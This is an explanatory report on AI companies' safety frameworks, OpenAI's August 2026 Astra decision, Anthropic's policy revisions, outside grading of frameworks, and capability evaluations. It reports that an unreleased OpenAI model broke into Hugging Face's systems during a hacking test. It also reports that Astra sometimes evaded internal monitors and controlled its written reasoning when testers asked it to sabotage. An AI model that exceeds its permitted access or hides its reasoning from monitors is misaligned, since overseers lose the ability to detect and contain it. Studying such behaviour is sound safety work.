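The same equation can also be used to work out how capable a model may be, given its safeguards. Campos and colleagues point out that developers have few safeguards against the gravest risks, so in practice the strength of the safeguards is often fixed and the developer can vary the model's capability instead. Suppose the best available safeguards stop 70% of assisted attempts. The model can then add at most 0.0133 successes a year before safeguards are applied, enough to raise each group's chance of success from 0.1% to about 0.23%.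 The developer would have to hold back any more capable model until it had better safeguards.

### Thresholds in words

Company frameworks mostly describe danger levels in words. OpenAI's framework is fairly precise about severity. It counts harm as severe if thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or if economic losses reach hundreds of billions of dollars, but it doesn't specify what probability of such harm is acceptable.

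OpenAI tracks three areas of capability (biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and sets two thresholds for each, High and Critical. A High model significantly increases the risk from existing routes to severe harm, while a Critical model creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat. OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it also needs them during development, even if it doesn't plan a release.

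AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that this wording "doesn't really say anything", because sufficiently minimising the risk would be the right standard at any level of danger. Google DeepMind (2025) similarly promises "explicit determinations of risk acceptability" in its framework, a phrase that doesn't specify how much risk the company will accept.

Companies do use numbers for individual tests and safeguards. When OpenAI tested its GPT-6 Astra model for Critical biological abilities, it chose pass marks for several new tests after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that setting them was difficult. OpenAI's framework also tells staff to choose a target for how well each safeguard should work. The pass marks and safeguard targets correspond to the two indicators in the SaferAI scheme.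 Without a stated tolerance, however, a reader can't work out whether a given target is strict enough for a given score.

Rules written in words rather than numbers can also lead to disputes about when they apply. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without extra safeguards that the company's framework required. According to Fortune (2026), the dispute was partly about whether the model had enough autonomy to trigger them. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, said that OpenAI seemed to be calling the criteria ambiguous, but that they did not look ambiguous to him. A numerical threshold for autonomy could have settled which rule applied, though it wouldn't have shown that the rule was good.

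### False precision or honest guesses?

A tolerance of 0.004 attacks a year rests on several guesses, although it looks like a measurement. In the worked example, reasonable-sounding changes raised the required safeguard from 60% to almost 98%. The record of AI-assisted biological attacks is too small to show which row of the table is right. A company that wanted to release its model could choose the row that allowed it to, and a regulator would struggle to prove the company wrong. Even Campos and colleagues, who favour numbers, concede that linking a test score to an amount of risk "remains challenging" with current methods, so they accept verbal descriptions of severity for now.

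*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, makes the opposite case, in favour of numerical risk estimates. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about advanced AI, published the paper as the three authors' own view. They think disaster is the most likely result if anyone builds superintelligent AI with today's understanding, but their argument for numerical estimates doesn't depend on that belief. A company that goes ahead with a model has in effect judged its risk to be acceptable, and if it writes down the estimate behind that judgement, other people can criticise it.

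Companies might object that critics would call their numbers wrong. Collman and colleagues respond that inviting such criticism is largely the purpose of publishing them. A company that understands a risk poorly should give a wide range, which they would consider good risk assessment. They cite NASA, which publishes both its estimates of the chance of catastrophic failure and the levels at which it would halt.

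Critics complain that developers list the dangers they can think of instead of estimating the total risk, including the chance that they have missed something. Collman and colleagues reviewed five frameworks published by March 2025, including an older version of OpenAI's, and found that none provided for assigning probabilities to risks.

In the worked example, suppose there is a 10% chance that testers miss the model's dangerous ability, so the company never switches the safeguards on. The expected addition becomes 0.9 × 0.004 + 0.1 × 0.04, or 0.0076 successes a year, nearly double the tolerance. Even if the filters worked perfectly whenever they were on, the missed cases would still add 0.004, which is the whole tolerance. The developer would therefore do better to spend its next million on testing than on filters, but it probably could not work that out from the words "sufficiently minimize".

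False precision is a strong objection to a single figure, but a weaker one to a published range that states the guesses behind it. Five of the six rows in the table require safeguards that stop at least 90% of assisted attempts, and a safeguard that stops half fails in every row. This is useful even though nobody knows which row is correct. Thresholds described in words depend on the same guesses without showing them.

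Numerical estimates are least useful for loss of control, because there are no past attempts or success rates to base them on. An estimate of that risk may reflect little more than what a few people believed. Outsiders could still learn from it that those people had accepted, say, a 1% chance of catastrophe, and many outsiders would want to know that.

### OpenAI's Astra decision

In August 2026 OpenAI had to apply the Critical part of its framework for the first time. A model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal.

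The framework required OpenAI to "halt further development" of such a model until the company had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. When OpenAI published the framework in April 2025, it had specified standards only for the High level, and it expected to update the document before any model went beyond that level.

During a hacking test, a different unreleased OpenAI model had already broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI responded by restricting what models could do in its research computing clusters.

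On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then still in development, had reached the Critical level. According to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had reached this conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and test results from the previous few days. It paused only the internal work on Astra that did not meet new security controls, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. An official confirmed to Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily told the White House of the delay. Axios thought this might be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risks.

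OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, gave more details. The company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and was still holding back its largest planned run. It had yet to resume many Astra workloads. The new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored, a considerable amount for a company short of chips. If the system flagged a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff were expected to pause the work unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also rewriting the framework, because its models were approaching or reaching levels that had been hypothetical when it wrote most of the document.

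OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it designated Astra as Critical and judged the safeguards sufficient for release. Its experts had watched Astra build working attacks on a hardened browser and operating system without guidance. But Irregular, an outside security firm, saw no successful attack on fully hardened targets, so the designation was a matter of judgement, and OpenAI chose the more cautious one. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI would at first restrict the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers. The general release came on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement.

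| Date in 2026 | What the framework asked for | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August: Critical level possible | Extra safeguards during development for a model that has reached the Critical level or that OpenAI forecasts will reach it | Added security and monitoring; paused Astra work that fell short of the new controls and let other Astra work continue |
| 18 August: still undecided | The same, and a halt for a Critical model until OpenAI has specified a Critical standard | Kept many Astra workloads and the largest training run on hold; continued smaller-scale training |
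| 28 August: still undecided | The same | Restarted the large run under new security requirements |
| 1 September: Critical level confirmed | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, on the advice of an internal Safety Advisory Group, with the final decision left to company leaders | Judged the safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September: release | Publish the test results, the reasons for release and information about safeguards | Published a system card with a summary of its internal safeguards report |

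The threshold clearly affected what OpenAI did. From 7 August, OpenAI applied stricter controls to Astra than to its other models, and work that did not meet them had to wait. It is less clear how long this delayed the release, because OpenAI had not announced a date beforehand.

The two-week training pause is weaker evidence that the threshold affected OpenAI's decisions than it first appears, because OpenAI might well have paused for two weeks without the framework. On 18 August, OpenAI gave both the Hugging Face incident and the Astra finding as reasons for slowing down. On 1 September, it wrote that the two-week pause came after the Hugging Face incident and was meant to harden the training infrastructure.

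Whether OpenAI obeyed the instruction to halt depends on how one reads it. On the reading most favorable to OpenAI, the instruction applies only once a model has definitely reached the Critical level, and the company already had safeguards it considered adequate by 1 September. On a stricter reading, a developer that cannot rule out the Critical level should act as if the model has reached it, so OpenAI should have stopped all development of Astra on 7 August until it had specified a Critical standard. The stricter reading makes more sense as safety policy, because otherwise a company could continue development by taking longer to decide whether a model has reached the Critical level.

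It is also uncertain whether OpenAI ever specified such a standard. In its September announcement, it wrote that safeguards must "robustly prevent" malicious use and "rapidly detect and contain" harmful actions by the model itself, but it set no measurable level for either aim. Neither that announcement nor OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with the model, mentions a finished revision of the framework. The company may have had a detailed standard internally, since the framework does not require it to publish one.

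Outsiders also can't fully check the judgement that the safeguards were sufficient. The Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation and OpenAI's leaders made the decision, using a report that the company published only in summary. OpenAI withheld some details because they could help attackers, which is reasonable. But under the framework, such a report should also assess the residual risk, and that assessment is the part most relevant to how much risk OpenAI had accepted.

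Astra refused 91.5% of a fixed set of prompts designed to trick models into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This published figure is a rate per prompt for the model without its other safeguards, so it can't be used directly in the worked example, which requires a rate per attacker. If someone could try ten such prompts, each with an independent 8.5% chance of working, at least one would succeed about 59% of the time. OpenAI relies on filters, monitoring and account bans to catch people who keep trying.

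When OpenAI released Astra, it disclosed that monitoring the model's own behaviour also has a weakness. Astra controls what appears in its written reasoning better than its predecessor did, and it could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break safety restrictions. The release therefore depended partly on the model continuing to behave well when nobody had told it to misbehave.

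California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, so breaching the halt instruction could in principle have legal consequences. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it complies with California and EU rules. That document describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of OpenAI's approach, but says it includes internal practices beyond what the law requires. A prosecutor would therefore probably have to show that the halt instruction was legally binding before arguing that OpenAI had breached it.

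## What company safety frameworks commit to, and how they have changed

OpenAI could keep working on Astra partly because its framework did not specify when a halt had to begin. Most other developers' frameworks leave at least as much unspecified. Each company chooses which dangers to watch for, at what levels to act and who decides, and it can change any of these choices. Several companies have softened or dropped early promises to stop if a model became too dangerous.

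### Six companies compared

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the current version, has four capability thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help someone with, for example, an undergraduate science degree make a known type of weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. It crosses the higher one if a well-funded team could use it in place of the rare specialists needed to develop a new weapon. The other two cover AI systems in a position to sabotage the work people trust them with, and models that could automate research, especially AI research.

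Anthropic's policy has no separate threshold for cyberattacks. This is odd, given that the company's Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and browsers, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). OpenAI has a cyber threshold, which it applied to Astra.

Google DeepMind's framework covered the broadest range of risks of the 12 graded in SaferAI's study, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. It included cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and automated AI research, and was the only one to cover all four of these risks. Meta was more concrete about how harm would happen. One of its scenarios is a fully automated break-in to the computer systems of a large company that has installed every security update. xAI set out five steps by which someone might use AI to build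 a biological or chemical weapon, and defined catastrophic misuse as more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage.

xAI had also put specific capability thresholds in a draft of its framework. Its Grok 4 model, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's cyber thresholds. The final framework came out in August without them.

The companies differ most in who has veto power. The table's entries for Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI are based on SaferAI's account of their 2025 frameworks and the Future of Life Institute's mid-2026 review.

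| Company | Who decides | What would stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | Chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer; the board and a separate trust must also approve if the case leans heavily on rivals' risks | A promised delay in two situations that depend on competitors; otherwise the company's discretion |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | Company leaders, advised by the Safety Advisory Group; a board committee can reverse them | Insufficient safeguards block the release of a High model; development of a Critical model halts until standards exist |
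| Google DeepMind | No clearly identified body can halt a release independently of executives | Little: reviewers judged that it had in effect voided its earlier pause commitments |
| Meta | A leadership team; no stated board power over releases | In 2025, failed safeguards on a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe; weaker since |
| Microsoft | Designated senior executives | No clear, binding commitment to halt |
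| xAI | No defined decision-maker | xAI "may" temporarily shut a system down |

Where a decision-maker can be identified, it is management, which also has the strongest interest in launching. OpenAI's leaders can decide without the Safety Advisory Group taking part. OpenAI's board committee is a check on management only if directors are willing to overrule it.

None of the three Chinese companies that the Future of Life Institute graded (Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai) had published a framework by June 2026. Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, had promised one at the Seoul summit, as had France's Mistral, which had not published one either. The institute's reviewers gave the Chinese companies some credit for working under binding national rules, but criticised them for leaving the subject to the government.

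### How outsiders grade them

SaferAI's researchers turned the risk management scheme of Campos and colleagues into 65 criteria, weighted by importance, and scored each of the 12 companies on each criterion from 0% to 100%. SaferAI published its reasoning for all 780 scores, with supporting quotations and suggestions for improvement. Two researchers did the first scoring and two more checked it for consistency. Firm commitments ("we will") scored higher than discretionary ones ("we may consider").

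Anthropic scored highest with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI, and the Canadian company Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best provision from any of the 12 on each criterion would score 54%. Much of that improvement would be easy in principle, because the gap between ordinary and best practice was widest in governance (20% against 75%), where steps such as appointing a risk officer or commissioning an audit don't depend on scientific advances. The best provisions combined reached only 39% on risk analysis and evaluation.

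Some parts were close to empty across the industry:

- No company scored above 10% on looking for kinds of risk it had not already listed.
- All 12 scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance.
- None scored above 10% on measurable targets for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get round them.
- The median score for measures against loss of control was 6%, because companies mostly described research they hoped to do.
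- All 12 scored zero on promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators report.

These scores measure companies' written commitments, not their conduct. A company with careful staff scores badly if its document lacks detail, and a company can score well with a detailed document that it ignores. SaferAI gives the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card (a document describing a model and its tests) despite having committed to share its results. The criteria also give points for making a commitment, not for its quality, so a capability threshold earns points even if it is set far too high.

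The scores also depend on judgement, both in the marks and in how they are weighted. Meta beat Google DeepMind by 21% to 20%, largely because Google DeepMind used more discretionary wording. AI Lab Watch, which looks at a broader range of safety work, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI also discloses that it helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Anthropic's top score was for version 2.2 of its policy, which it replaced in February 2026.

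The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, assesses companies' conduct as well as their documents. Its summer 2026 index covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, ranging from safety frameworks and risk assessment to present harms and the treatment of whistleblowers. The institute gathered public evidence up to 3 June and sent the companies a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades for the areas they knew, choosing their own weights, and the institute averaged the grades.

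| Company | SaferAI score | Institute's grade for safety framework | Institute's overall grade (maximum 4.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B− | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C (2.28) |
| Meta | 21% | C− | D+ (1.32) |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C (2.01) |
| Microsoft | 18% | Not covered | Not covered |
| xAI | 16% | D | F (0.65) |
| Z.ai | No framework | D− | D− (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | No framework | D− | D− (0.87) |
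| DeepSeek | No framework | F | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | No framework | F | F (0.33) |

The two gradings agree on the leaders, but this is weaker confirmation because they are not fully independent. The institute's own panel graded the safety frameworks, but it used SaferAI's indicators and some of SaferAI's evidence. A few of the institute's other indicators measure agreement with the institute itself, such as whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence or filled in the institute's survey. The low grades for firms that published nothing are hard to dispute, but the difference between a C and a C+ deserves little attention.

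### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023. The company promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. It defined AI Safety Levels, each a set of required safeguards, and left the higher levels mostly unspecified until it knew more about the models that would need them. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months.

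The first big revision, version 2.0 of October 2024, kept the promise but loosened much of the procedure around it. Anthropic no longer had to run tests it had specified in advance, or leave a sixfold margin between the point of testing and the point of danger. It also extended the interval between full assessments from three months to six. In its log of changes, Anthropic (2026) admitted to several lapses under the old rules, including finishing one round of tests three days late and leaving basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability out of some tests. It judged the risk from these lapses minimal and concluded that its policy needed more flexibility and better tracking.

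In May 2025 Anthropic activated its third level of safeguards for the first time. That month it also narrowed the level's security standard, which no longer required protecting a model against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to happen through a trick that defeated the filters than through theft by an employee. The argument may well be right, but an outsider can't easily tell whether a company is correcting a standard or weakening it just before having to meet it.

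Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework, dated 24 February 2026, removed the central promise. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. It says it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations by itself. For a model that could help with new biological weapons, for example, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to steal the model or reliably defeat its filters. Its own plan is to extend its existing protections to more uses and to advise policymakers on the threat.

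Anthropic replaced the promise with two new documents. One is a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that the company grades itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. The other is a risk report, published every three to six months, in which it assesses the overall risk from its models and explains whether the benefits justify that risk. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe, pervasive misalignment (a model pursuing goals its makers did not intend) is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. If such misalignment had gone unnoticed, the report says, catastrophic harm would be "somewhat likely to be mitigated". This is candid, but the new policy does not oblige Anthropic to stop, whatever a risk report concludes.

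Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for version 3.0. Its thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial had not settled the matter, and more powerful models were available by the time it ended. The American government had shifted its priorities towards competitiveness. Some of the highest safeguards might also be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report that called the strictest standard for protecting model weights "currently not possible".

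The real ambiguity about whether a model has crossed a threshold is a better reason to set cautious thresholds than to drop the promise to pause. Anthropic had already handled it cautiously, by adding safeguards when it could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. The argument from impossibility is stranger, because a promise not to build a model without adequate safeguards matters most when nobody knows how to build them, which is when Anthropic found it could not keep the promise.

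Anthropic's best defence is that it was open about the change. It could have kept the promise and defined the higher levels so weakly that it would always pass, but it rejected that option because doing so would "undermine the intended spirit" of the policy. A weaker promise that a company will keep is also more useful to a government than a stronger one that the company will abandon in a crisis, because the government can plan for what the weaker promise leaves out.

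Critics reply that a company's commitment is worth little if the company can revise it once it starts to constrain the company's actions. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The timing partly supports the critics. On 10 February, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating entry-level AI research, but that this was getting harder to rule out with confidence. It replaced the policy two weeks later. Anthropic wrote that it wanted to restructure the policy "before we reach these higher levels".

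It has revised the policy four more times, not always in the same direction:

| Version | Date in 2026 | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 2 April | Clarified the threshold for automated AI research; stated that Anthropic remains free to pause even when the policy does not require it |
| 3.2 | 29 April | Let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board, demand outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers |
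| 3.3 | 26 May | Revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July | Revised the automated-research threshold again; required at least 200 staff, rather than all regular-clearance staff, to see the full risk reports; required Anthropic to disclose when it removes material from the public version |

Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as the latest on 2 December.

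Anthropic's threshold for automated research determines when it must have a heavily redacted risk report reviewed externally, and when its remaining promises to delay a model can apply. A small change in the threshold's definition can therefore postpone these duties. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation seems to have doubled the pace of AI progress. Version 3.4 specifies that the pace must actually have risen. If progress would have slowed to half its old rate without AI tools, and the tools bring it back to that rate, the threshold is not crossed, even though AI has doubled the pace compared with a world without it. Anthropic reasons that such a trend would probably continue rather than accelerate.

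One of the roadmap's goals was for Anthropic to develop an internal method for defeating its own biological and chemical weapons filters that worked at least as well as the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to find flaws. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it met this goal on 6 October, almost three months early, though the company both set the goal and judged the result. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic now plans a policy on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027.

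Anthropic has already slowed down once without waiting for that policy. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed a delay to the company's next model. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) puts the delay at six weeks. News reports differ on what Anthropic held back. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes a delay in training, while *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in general releases. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still rejects a full stop as "both infeasible and undesirable", though he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. The delay shows that a company can slow down without a binding promise, but the company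 alone then decides the length and conditions.

### If a competitor is less careful

Anthropic's main argument for version 3.0 was about competitors, and it had already appeared in version 2.2. That version allowed Anthropic to consider lowering its required safeguards if another developer had built something equally dangerous without equivalent protection, because Anthropic's own addition to the risk would then be small. OpenAI has a similar exception. Meta's condition that a model must "uniquely enable" a catastrophe has much the same effect, because a model that only matches a rival's would not meet it.

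Suppose two companies, Careful and Careless, sell equally capable models, and 100 people a year try to misuse them, 50 starting with each. Careful's safeguards stop 90% of attempts, and Careful is considering lowering them to Careless's level. Whether the argument works in this case depends on how good Careless's safeguards are and on whether people refused by one model then try the other.

| Careless's safeguards | People who are refused | Successes if Careful keeps its safeguards | Successes if Careful copies Careless |
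|---|---|---|---|
| Stop 50% | Give up | 30 | 50 |
| Stop 50% | Try the other model once | 55 | 75 |
| Stop nothing | Give up | 55 | 100 |
| Stop nothing | Try the other model once | 100 | 100 |

Careful can relax its safeguards without adding successful attacks only if Careless has no safeguards and everyone Careful refuses switches to Careless. In the other cases, relaxing them adds between 20 and 45 successful attacks. OpenAI's clause allows a company to relax its safeguards only if overall risk does not meaningfully increase, so on a literal reading it should almost never apply. To judge whether it does, OpenAI would need to know how attackers behave when a model refuses them, but there is little good evidence on this.

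Anthropic's argument against pausing while its rivals continue is stronger. Suppose Careful withdraws its model, so all 100 people start with Careless, which stops 50% of attempts, and 50 people succeed. If refused people give up, that is worse than keeping Careful in the market, where 30 would succeed. If refused people try the other model, it is slightly better, because 55 would succeed with both models available. A careful company's pause can therefore increase misuse if its safeguards are better than its rival's and the people it refuses tend to give up.

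The argument is weaker for loss of control, because each new model is itself a source of danger. If each company's model has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the combined chance is about 2%, and a pause by Careful cuts it to 1%. Anthropic would answer that a company that pauses also loses its ability to do safety research that helps everyone. That research could justify continuing if Careful's own model is fairly safe. With a 0.2% risk from its own model, Careful would lower the total risk by continuing if its research brought Careless's risk below about 0.8%. With a 1% risk of its own, it would have to eliminate Careless's risk completely just to match the effect of pausing.

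These clauses also affect each other. Suppose Careful and a third company both stop 90% of attempts, and both have clauses that let them match a weaker rival. One bad release by Careless would let both relax their safeguards without breaking their frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers saw this as a general weakness of developers' frameworks, in which "strict application is not required when competitors do not apply similar practices".

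OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks differ on what the company must do when it doesn't know how careful its rivals are. OpenAI has to confirm a rival's lapse before it relaxes any of its own requirements. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's framework instead requires evidence about rivals before the company is bound to delay. Anthropic promises to delay a model that crosses the automated-research threshold if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or strong evidence that every competitor with one has contained the risk. It concedes that it will often lack the information to tell.

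Neither promise applies if Anthropic is in a close race with even one careless rival. It would still have to publish its reasoning, and if that reasoning relied heavily on the rival's risks, its board and the trust would have to approve the decision. But the policy no longer requires Anthropic to wait in a close race, when a company is most tempted to cut corners.

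## How capabilities and limits are measured

Anthropic's remaining promises to delay a model depend on whether the model has crossed a threshold, as did OpenAI's extra controls on Astra. Companies check this with capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, especially which dangerous tasks it can do or help with. Testers can't have a model help release a real pathogen to see how much harm results, so they measure something safer and infer the danger from that.

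### From a threat to a score

Testers start by choosing a threat, such as a novice who tries to make a known virus with a chatbot's help. The assessment leaves out any threat they overlook, so it makes the total risk look too low. If they imagine an attacker with a well-equipped laboratory and years to work, they will find more danger than most real attackers pose.

Evaluators then pick a task to represent the threat, perhaps answering written questions about laboratory work or producing a harmless virus. The result overstates the threat if the task omits hard parts, such as buying materials without attracting attention, and understates it if the rules forbid a shortcut that a real attacker would take.

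The third step is elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out a model's full ability through tools, prompting or further training. A model that fails when given a one-line instruction may succeed with a code editor and ten tries, so weak elicitation underestimates its ability. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that language models working alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices were evidently not getting the best out of the models. Testers can also overdo elicitation by giving hints or by spending weeks on tuning that few criminals could match. Too much elicitation is usually safer than too little, because users find and share tricks after a release, and testers have to guess what those will be.

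Uplift is how much better people do at a harmful task with a model than without it, so it depends on what tools the comparison group has. Comparing chatbot users with people who have no tools exaggerates uplift, since real attackers have search engines. If people in the comparison group secretly use AI, measured uplift comes out too low.

Finally, testers use the score to estimate the real-world danger. They also need outside facts, such as how many people would attempt the attack and how well their targets are defended. The earlier errors do not reliably cancel out. A test can understate a model's abilities through poor prompting and overstate an attacker's chances by leaving out defenders, and testers can't tell from the score alone which error is larger.

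### Question sets

The easiest test to run is a fixed set of problems with known answers, which a developer can repeat on every new version of a model. Zhang and colleagues tested people on eight such sets about biology relevant to weapons, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest problems. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true values that fit the data, was 2.63 to 6.87.

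That is a large effect, but all the work was done on a screen. Someone can correctly answer a question about growing cells and still contaminate the cultures in a lab. Scores can also be too high because the test answers have leaked into a model's training data.

Small task sets also give imprecise scores. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a set of 100 routine tasks in November 2026. The score of a model that got 80 right would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way, even if the tasks were a perfect sample of laboratory work.

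Question sets also saturate, meaning the best models score so close to the top that their scores no longer distinguish them. This limits the sets' use in safety assessments, because a model that fails an easy biology test probably can't guide a novice through a hard procedure, but passing the test doesn't show that a model can.

### Agent tasks and time horizons

Agent tasks come closer to real work. The tester gives a model tools and a job, such as repairing a program, and checks the result. METR, a non-profit evaluator, uses the results to estimate a "time horizon", the task length at which the model succeeds 50% of the time. It times skilled people on each task, records how often the model succeeds on tasks of different lengths, and fits a curve. Task length means how long the task takes a skilled person, not how long the model runs.

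*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour for the best model in March 2025. At that pace, test results go out of date quickly, because the leading models' horizon roughly triples in six months.

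The choice of a 50% success rate greatly affects the result. In early 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the longest 50% horizon METR had measured by January 2026 was about five hours. The shorter figure is more relevant to an employer who wants dependable work, while the longer one, or an even longer one, is more relevant to a hacker who can try again after each failure.

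METR has also had trouble with saturation. METR (2026) explained that most of its original tasks took people eight hours or less. When it tested Claude Opus 4.6, the estimated time horizon was about 12 hours, but the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, attributes the wide interval to the task set being nearly saturated and having too few long tasks. Adding longer tasks is expensive, because having two people attempt each of fifty 32-hour tasks takes 3,200 hours of skilled labour.

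*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outside analysis published under a pseudonym, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% across different ways of handling uncertainty in how long tasks take humans. The horizons themselves were much less certain. A systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between one person and another, would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. METR's data are therefore better evidence of how fast models are improving than of how capable a given model is, which is what capability thresholds depend on.

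Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises METR's tasks as unrealistic, and the newest results partly support the objection. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also tested models on work that is hard to score automatically. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, although METR found that they were improving on hard-to-score tasks too. This gap matters less for threats such as hacking, where the attacker learns fairly quickly whether an attack has worked, than for threats that involve choosing a research direction, which takes judgement.

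For hacking, AISI publishes its own time horizons, based on an 80% success rate. In February 2026 it estimated that they were doubling every 4.7 months, down from eight months in its estimate the previous November, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. It had limited each model to 2.5 million tokens, the chunks of text that models read and write. In a later AISI test with a limit of 100 million, results were still improving when models reached the limit. The time horizons measured under the lower limit therefore probably understate what a well-funded attacker could do.

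### Simulated networks

Many hacking tests are isolated puzzles in which the model has to find a hidden piece of text. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* suggests these tests may be close to saturation. No model had solved any of AISI's expert-level puzzles before April 2025, but Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, solved 73% of them in spring 2026.

Real attackers have to chain many steps together, so AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. One called The Last Ones has 32 steps and would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts, though the network was weakly defended.

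Zero Energy, the successor, is much harder. AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The network follows many good defensive practices, and nobody planted a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke in without human help in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

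Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the details:

| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that it had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

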